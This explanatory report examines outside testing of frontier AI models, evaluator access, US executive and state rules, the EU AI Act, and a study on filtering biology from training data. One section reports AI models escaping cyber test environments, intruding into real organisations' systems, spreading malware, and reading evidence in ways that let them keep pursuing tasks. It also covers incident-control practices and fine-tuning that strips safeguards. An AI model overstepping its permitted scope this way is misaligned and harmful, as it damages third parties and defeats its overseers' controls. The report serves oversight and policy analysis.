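Charnock and colleagues propose matching outside testers' access to the size of the change in a model. Black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. A significant jump in capability would call for grey-box access and substantial information. They reserve white-box access and comprehensive information for cases such as a step change, or a release decision that depends on the result. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish UK AISI's range, so it would presumably need at least grey-box access. They believe the three levels correspond to the EU Code of Practice's standards for "appropriate" access, which the code does not define in practice.

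Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can provide. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and take less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Acknowledging this makes the proposal more believable, even though several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate models and could gain from more demand for audits.

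Deeper access creates security risks. Someone with an evaluator's account could try to reconstruct the model, learn how to get around its classifiers or use an unrestricted version for an attack. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, compare six types of access with seven risks, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access that remains open after the test ends. They rate each combination by severity, match protections to the risks and assign responsibility to the developer, the evaluator or both. Developers and evaluators could then use a shared set of access tiers instead of each pair negotiating security from scratch. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part in its workshops, so developers' concerns were well represented.

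The seven risks mostly concern what people might do to a model or with it. They do not include the risk that a model might attack somebody else while being tested. This had already happened when the paper appeared in May 2026, but neither the developers nor the evaluators had noticed.

### When models under test entered real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and a week later published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

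Three Claude models had each entered a real organisation's systems during capture-the-flag tests at Irregular, an Israeli company that evaluates models for several developers. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left one open. In the case Anthropic considered most serious at the time, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, the model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had detected the intrusion.

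Other developers had the same problem at Irregular. OpenAI disclosed a case there on 4 August, and Meta disclosed one the next day (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Irregular attributed all the cases to a single fault in its test environment and said that no model had escaped from a sealed system. It declined to tell a journalist whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Another case, involving Google, emerged in September. Google said that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May and had stopped each time (TechRadar, *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*).

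Irregular says it notified all four developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) found that the public learned of the cases separately, hearing from Google last. Each developer disclosed only its own part, so for weeks outsiders could not see the full extent of a fault at one shared evaluator.

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. The open connection had therefore gone unnoticed for about half a year. The company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

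On 4 August, UK AISI reported an incident of its own. Its researchers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew much of that explanation after a longer investigation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that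 let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

This is evaluation awareness in reverse, with models treating the real world as a test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The improvement is encouraging, but evaluators can't easily tell from either figure how the models would behave on a real network. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

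The investigation also shows why deep access is useful. Anthropic could rerun the models from chosen points and examine their internal activity, which an evaluator with only transcripts cannot do. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR. METR will have at least eight weeks, far longer than the few days evaluators often get before a release, as well as wide access to transcripts and interviews with staff who may share confidential information.

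### New rules for testers

Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July cases. It had resumed them under new conditions by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Evaluators must now isolate the test from the internet by default, verify the isolation before each evaluation, and check that the task has a solution, since models are more likely to stray when it does not. The instructions must specify which systems are in scope, and a live monitor must end any run that goes beyond them. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope.

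These conditions respond to the difficulty of measuring a model's full ability safely. Evaluators remove safeguards to measure that ability, and Anthropic notes that cyber tests also reward persistence in getting around obstacles. Anthropic later assessed that the classifiers on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Leaving the classifiers on during a test would have been safer, but the evaluators would have learned much less about what the model could do.

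The pause also reduced oversight, because outside evaluators could not run cyber tests on Anthropic's unreleased models for several weeks. It showed more clearly how much they depended on the developer, since Anthropic decided when and on what terms they could resume. The pause was hard to fault given what had happened, but a less scrupulous company could use a similar safety argument to keep unwelcome evaluators out.

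The US government published its own guidance on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. CAISI helped write them under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov explains that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence".

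The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. As The National Law Review points out, the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber security incident a computer system is the target. The definition excludes actions that an outside attacker induced. The practices cover five stages:

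- **Prepare:** limit what an agent can reach, on the assumption that it will often find and exploit gaps, and assess the risk before each run or group of runs.
- **Detect:** monitor the agent and its network traffic, and keep the monitors out of its reach.
- **Respond:** shut down the agent, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence.
- **Recover:** restart only after checking that the stronger controls would have caught the incident.
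- **Report:** notify the affected organisations, meet any legal duties, and voluntarily share incidents and near misses with the government.

The agencies also want organisations to have independent evaluators assess their controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. After the summer's events, those evaluators' own test environments need the same scrutiny. The guidance is not binding, but The National Law Review's contributors expect it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

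In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objected that the guidance is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents. He counted roughly 30 cases that four developers had disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His company sells security services to potential victims, and his count includes incidents in both training and tests. Still, the organisations in Anthropic's July cases took no part in the evaluations, and the guidance gives such outsiders little help in detecting an intrusion before the developer tells them.

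## Who can require a test: Executive Order 14409, the White House accord, the EU and Illinois

The federal practices for test incidents are not binding, and CAISI tests models only under agreements that developers chose to sign. In June 2026 President Trump expanded the government's role in testing but kept testing voluntary. The European Union and several American states have passed binding laws, but these mostly regulate how a company manages and reports its risks. Only the EU's law clearly lets a public authority pull a model from the market.

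### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a test and a voluntary framework for using it. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, got only a consulting role. The order does not mention CAISI, although the centre has experience testing models.

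The test is a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities. A model that reaches a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order does not define the term further, and Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the threshold is also classified.

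The benchmark does not include biology, so a model that could greatly help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model.

The process starts when a developer asks officials whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The two sides then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might use covered models for defence. It also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The scheme is largely an attempt to gain time, since the government gets a model first, then selected defenders, then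 everyone else.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Officials who dislike a test result can warn the developer or ask for changes, but this section gives them no power to stop the release.

Officials may have other powers. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls in June, which in effect took them off the market. It then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that members of Congress consider how such steps affect companies' compliance with the order. A developer might volunteer its next model to avoid a similar surprise,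 or might hesitate to show officials a model that they could then restrict.

### Thirty days before which release?

Under section 3(b)(ii) of the order, the government gets access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service also reads the clause as referring to release to trusted partners. Press accounts often describe the 30 days instead as a review before public release. Forlini, for example, wrote that developers have up to 30 days to submit models "prior to their public release".

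Suppose a developer gives officials a covered model on 1 March. Hospitals and power companies could get it on 31 March, and the public might get it in June. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' head start should last. If the developer released the model to everyone at once, the two readings would have much the same result.

Thirty days is also a maximum. That is about 21 working days, near the long end of what outside evaluators usually get, so it should be enough for serious cyber testing if officials receive the model promptly and have enough staff.

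A May draft allowed 90 days. The final order does not explain the cut, but its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and calls for rapid deployment of the best technology. Three months would have been a long wait for developers whose lead over open-weight rivals is only several months. The draft may also have contributed to the confusion about the 30 days. Open Magazine's *Trump Administration Eyes Government Screening of Frontier AI Models Ahead of Launch*, relaying CNN, described the draft as a voluntary review before public release.

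### A framework that only participants can read

The administration met its deadline of 1 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and an official said talks with many more companies were under way. Unlike the benchmark, the framework is not classified, but the White House decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September, and nobody seems to have reported its publication since.

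Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly from unnamed people who attended briefings on 4 August. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

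That last request makes sense for testing but fits less well with the order's staged release. If officials wait for a nearly final version and then take 30 days, the trusted partners may get only a short head start unless the developer delays the public launch.

The exclusion of open models is a more serious gap, because developers cannot recall published weights, which makes testing before release most valuable for these models. Axios's sources said that the framework explicitly avoids restricting open models once developers have released them. One defence of the exclusion is that the strongest cyber capabilities appear first in closed models, so testing those gives defenders warning of what open models will soon be able to do. This works only as long as closed models stay ahead and officials pass on the warning.

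The secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small company training a powerful closed model cannot easily plan for a review whose terms only its larger rivals have read. However, smaller companies also attended the August meeting, according to Forlini.

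### The case for a voluntary scheme, and its critics

The administration argues mainly for speed. In the order, Trump credits America's lead in AI to its refusal to burden developers, and he wants the government to work with them to deploy secure technology quickly. Developers that take part can learn how their model performed on tests that draw on classified knowledge, and can get government help choosing its first users. Companies may reveal more if they expect help rather than a penalty.

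Sandbrink's reason for hiding biology test questions also supports keeping the cyber benchmark itself secret, and a public list of tests might give attackers ideas. But when the whole test is classified, outsiders cannot check how hard the evaluators tried to draw out a model's abilities. The administration could publish the framework's procedures, or the criteria for choosing partners, without revealing any tests.

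The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for concentrating authority in the NSA. It says the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order divides the work slightly more than this, because the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for developing the benchmark and the director must consult several officials. But all of these are in the executive branch, so the criticism is mostly right.

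The federation proposes that government-funded research centres with existing security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. Agencies would still make the final decision. Unlike many private evaluators, these centres do not depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on government sponsors, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them. They would probably be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from the department.

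The federation also complains that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners. It wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Without them, a regional power company cannot tell whether it qualifies, and nobody can easily check whether officials are favouring particular firms. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is commercially valuable, so the lack of criteria could become a problem even if everyone involved means well.

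The Congressional Research Service is more concerned about coverage. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find a risk. It also notes that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would make those systems attractive to attackers. Congress could respond by requiring some models to be tested before release, as a few bills would.

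### The White House accord

Instead of new legislation, the administration turned to another voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

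- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

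The accord covers more dangers than the order because it includes biology, but its external auditor has a different job from the NSA or UK AISI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes much of the accord's text, under which the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". An auditor could find that a monitor works as designed without learning how much the model would help a competent attacker. A good auditor might well run capability tests too, but the accord does not commit the company to them or require anyone to finish an audit before a release.

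The accord also lets the companies choose their auditors and methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common way of testing. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually make their audits comparable. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

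Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. AP also noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had promised them before.

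The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and agreed on several deadlines, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for setting up its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

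These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise. They are little help in judging the quality of the work, because a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to go further by hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this in September, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged to do the same. These evaluators can follow a model through training and ask staff why they made a decision.

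Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive such access. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic gave up the right to block them. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell the public that it removed something and whether it agreed with the reason.

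Anthropic's plan sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and so far only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without the company's approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The specialist evaluator for biological risks therefore has less freedom than the generalist one.

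The choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, raises a different concern because it has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Yet it pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Accenture would have much more to lose than METR by publishing a critical report, though this does not show that its work will be poor.

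OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, among them METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In the commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The pledge went much further than the accord, so OpenAI could honour the accord while retreating from the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes that this first phase will lead to fuller access.

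Embedded evaluators can learn far more than testers who get only an account for a week, and METR's right to publish its findings gives Anthropic a reason to take them seriously. But the developer still grants the access and can end it, and neither company appears to have given its evaluators a veto over a release.

### American tests before British ones

Voluntary testing also depends on governments tolerating each other's testers. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Politico reported the request (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*), and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). An American official told Politico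 that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

The stated reason, like the order's, is that whoever sees a powerful hacking model first has more time to repair its own systems. Axios's sources had said in August that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners under the framework.

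The extent of the disruption is hard to judge. Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to certain American organisations. But UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and its director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models.

The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, so one newspaper's account is the only source for the reversal. If the request had lasted, the public might have lost more than Britain, because UK AISI published its detailed results for Mythos Preview, while the order's benchmark is classified. Letting the Americans go first would do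 little harm if their review took days, but a full 30 days could leave the British with almost no time before release.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the developers are based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It does not require an outside evaluator.

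The requirement for outside testing comes from the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that don't sign must show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

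Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip the outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model whose risks someone has already assessed and found acceptable. It can also skip them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

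Both exceptions are sensible, but both could become too broad. Repeating a full outside evaluation for every minor update would waste experts' scarce time, but small increases in risk can add up over many updates. Evaluators are also in short supply, as the four developers' reliance on Irregular showed, but a developer with strict criteria for who is qualified might often find no one and use the exception.

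The developer decides whether to release the model, using its own criteria for acceptable risk. No authority has to approve a general-purpose model before it goes on the European market. Once it is on the market, the Commission can evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and under Article 93 it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers. The Commission could use them to remove a dangerous service from Europe, but not to remove downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

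### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois has gone further than any other state in requiring outside audits. Its SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The audits aren't tied to model releases, so if a company releases a model in February and is audited in November, the model will have been in use for nine months, and the company may have released two more. Yearly audits are therefore better suited to finding poor safety practices than to catching a dangerous model before release.

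California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and discloses the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply by reporting that none did, although this might embarrass the company.

Two newer Californian measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern auditors. According to Crowell & Moring, the state's autumn 2026 laws create a process for validating AI auditors. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of auditors, and SB 813 as a plan for the state to recognise private bodies that could certify developers' safety. Neither original plan would have required every frontier model to be tested. Validating auditors could help stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, a risk Brundage and colleagues identified. It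 could also make Illinois's audits more useful if the same auditors work in both states.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law much closer to SB 53, with requirements to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents quickly. Of all the provisions in these state laws, the prohibition came closest to requiring that a bad test result stop a release, though the developer would still have made the first judgement.

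According to Lawfare, the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold is meant to spare small companies, though startups dispute that it does. It could also miss a well-funded new company that trains a powerful model before earning much money.

| Rule | Who tests | What they examine | When | Can a bad result stop a release? |
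|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | NSA and other federal agencies | Cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Not under the order, though officials have used export controls |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An auditor that the company hires | Whether safety controls work | No fixed point | Only if the company decides so |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer and, for signatories, outside evaluators with two exceptions | Systemic risks, including biological and cyber misuse | Before release, with further checks later | The developer decides first; the Commission can later restrict or recall the model |
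| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | The developer's safety practices | Yearly from 2028 | The yearly schedule does not hold up a launch |
| California SB 53 | The developer; outsiders are optional | Catastrophic risks | Report due at release | No approval needed |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state vets the auditors | Auditors' fitness to do the work | Separate from any one release | No general duty to test |
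| New York RAISE Act | The developer; outsiders are optional | Severe risks and incidents | Framework in advance, incident reports afterwards | No approval needed |

Amodei wants a stronger rule than any of these. His June essay, summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, called for qualified third parties to test whether models pose cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks, or can automate research that could speed up those risks. Under his proposal, a government agency could then block or withdraw an unacceptable model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress was considering in October, also includes third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring.

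A power to block releases would close the largest gap in the American system, but it would make regulation depend much more on tests that are still immature. An AI agency would lack the decades of crash data and broadly agreed standards that aviation inspectors have. It might have to decide within weeks whether to keep a product worth billions off the market, based on a handful of attempts on a simulated network or a written biology exercise. It would sometimes block a safe model or allow a dangerous one. For cyber capabilities, where a model either completes an attack or does not, the evidence may already be good enough to justify a short delay while defenders prepare. The case for a longer ban, or for one based on biology tests alone, is weaker until evaluators can show how their scores relate to what people manage to do in practice.

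## Removing hazardous biology from training data: the Deep Ignorance experiment

Testing can find a dangerous ability only after a model has acquired it. The developer then has to suppress the ability, limit who can use it or withhold the model. Pretraining data filtering acts earlier, by removing hazardous material from the text the model learns from. A model trained without text on a hazardous subject should provide little information about it, even to someone who has the model's weights.

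*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) tested this idea by training language models from scratch with and without a large body of biology text. The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), UK AISI and the University of Oxford.

### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

Developers mostly deal with hazardous knowledge after pretraining, by fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests. This changes its answers but leaves most of its knowledge in the weights. Researchers have also developed "unlearning" methods, which use further training to try to erase or scramble the knowledge itself, but these seem to work less deeply than the name suggests. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning on a related task brings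 those abilities back.

If a model is pretrained on a thousand papers about a virus and then trained to refuse questions about it, someone with the weights only has to undo the refusal, because the model still retains the content of the papers. Existing safeguards on open-weight models typically fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text. If the papers were never in the training data, that person would have to find them and teach the model their content.

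This reasoning applies better to facts than to habits. Two other groups filtered toxic and other harmful text from training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of these models and found it only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and easier to corrupt with a prompt full of bad examples. They suspect that a model needs no precise information to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request, while scientific knowledge consists of details that appear in a small share of documents. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as speculation, and the model they tested had only 1.7 billion parameters (individual weights).

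### A word list, then a classifier

The filter started from 24,453 biology papers that accompany WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons. A language model extracted scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing from about 15,000 of these papers. After a second round of checks, the list had 6,178 terms. A search program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them, or 8.42% of roughly 410 million web documents.

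On a labelled sample, the list caught 98% of the papers it was supposed to catch. But between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless, depending on the sample. To reduce these false alarms, the second stage used a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to estimate the probability that each flagged document contained the unwanted knowledge.

The team set the classifier's threshold at about 1%, so a flagged document stayed in only if the classifier put the probability that it was harmful below about 1%. With a threshold of 50%, the two stages together would have removed only 0.94% of the web documents. The amount of biology a filter removes therefore depends heavily on the threshold the developer chooses.

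The full two-stage process added 0.83% to the computing needed to train one model, and took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips. Around two-thirds of the added computing went into preparing examples for the classifier, a step a developer would not have to repeat for every model. So the extra computing is not a serious objection to filtering.

### The models and the tests

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were English web text, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with many more scientific papers and worked instructions. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

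O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two versions of the filter. The strong version removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the web text and 9.36% in the final mixture. The weak version filtered the web text in the same way, but in the final mixture it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, and removed 4.96%.

"Deep Ignorance" measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio's 1,273 multiple-choice questions, which cover topics such as dual-use virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. Experts wrote the questions as proxies, testing knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks the background for more dangerous work, but the benchmark doesn't test that work directly.

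Many of the questions could be guessed. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answers. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly and kept the other 868. They also made a version that never shows the model the four answers together. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and count the most probable one as its choice. They could use 1,076 of the questions in this version.

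A filtered model might also score poorly because its training data contained fewer exam questions. "Deep Ignorance" tested this by training one filtered and one unfiltered model on almost 99,000 additional multiple-choice questions, screened to remove biology. Both models gained about two points on the proxy test, and the gap between them stayed the same.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
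|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio without guessable questions | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio with answers scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

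When the answers were scored separately, both filtered models performed at about the level of chance. Filtering looks less effective on the ordinary multiple-choice test, where the unfiltered model beat chance by 18 points and the weakly filtered one by 9. Some of the remaining 9 points may come from clever guessing that the clean-up missed, and some from real knowledge in documents that got through the filter.

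Scores on the general tests hardly changed, apart from a drop of 1.7 points on MMLU under the strong filter. The weak filter's gain of seven points on LAMBADA probably didn't come from filtering, since the extra training on exam questions changed scores on that test by eight to ten points with or without a filter. In EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*, the team said it was surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the data did so little damage, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

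### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The team compared filtering with two of the strongest methods that developers can apply after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains the model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity, while ordinary text is processed as before. Latent adversarial training teaches the model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity that tend to draw out unwanted answers. Before anyone tampered with the models, these methods and filtering did about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the answers were scored separately.

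O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, far longer than earlier studies had tried. The setup favored an attacker, because the collection included the papers from which experts had written the test questions. The team estimates that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by post-training methods.

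The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, much as a company might adapt a model for its own use. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' proxy scores did not change. This result may matter more in practice than that of the deliberate attack. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could accidentally remove a post-training safeguard, but it could not accidentally teach the model virology that those documents don't contain.

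Filtered models were more vulnerable than those with circuit breaking to prompts containing a series of solved examples. Directly manipulating the network's internal activity also raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not when the answers were scored separately. It may therefore only have improved their guessing. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection against both attacks.

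The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with errors, subtle in one version and absurd in another, and mixed the results into the last part of training. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the models even scored higher on several tests. The false papers may have made guessing easier by familiarising the models with the vocabulary.

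### Most resistant and still cheap to undo

In a footnote to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this safeguard would cost less than $100. They divided the chip time that O'Brien and colleagues had reported among the four fine-tuning runs, which gave about 10 hours on one advanced chip for each run, or $50 at $5 an hour.

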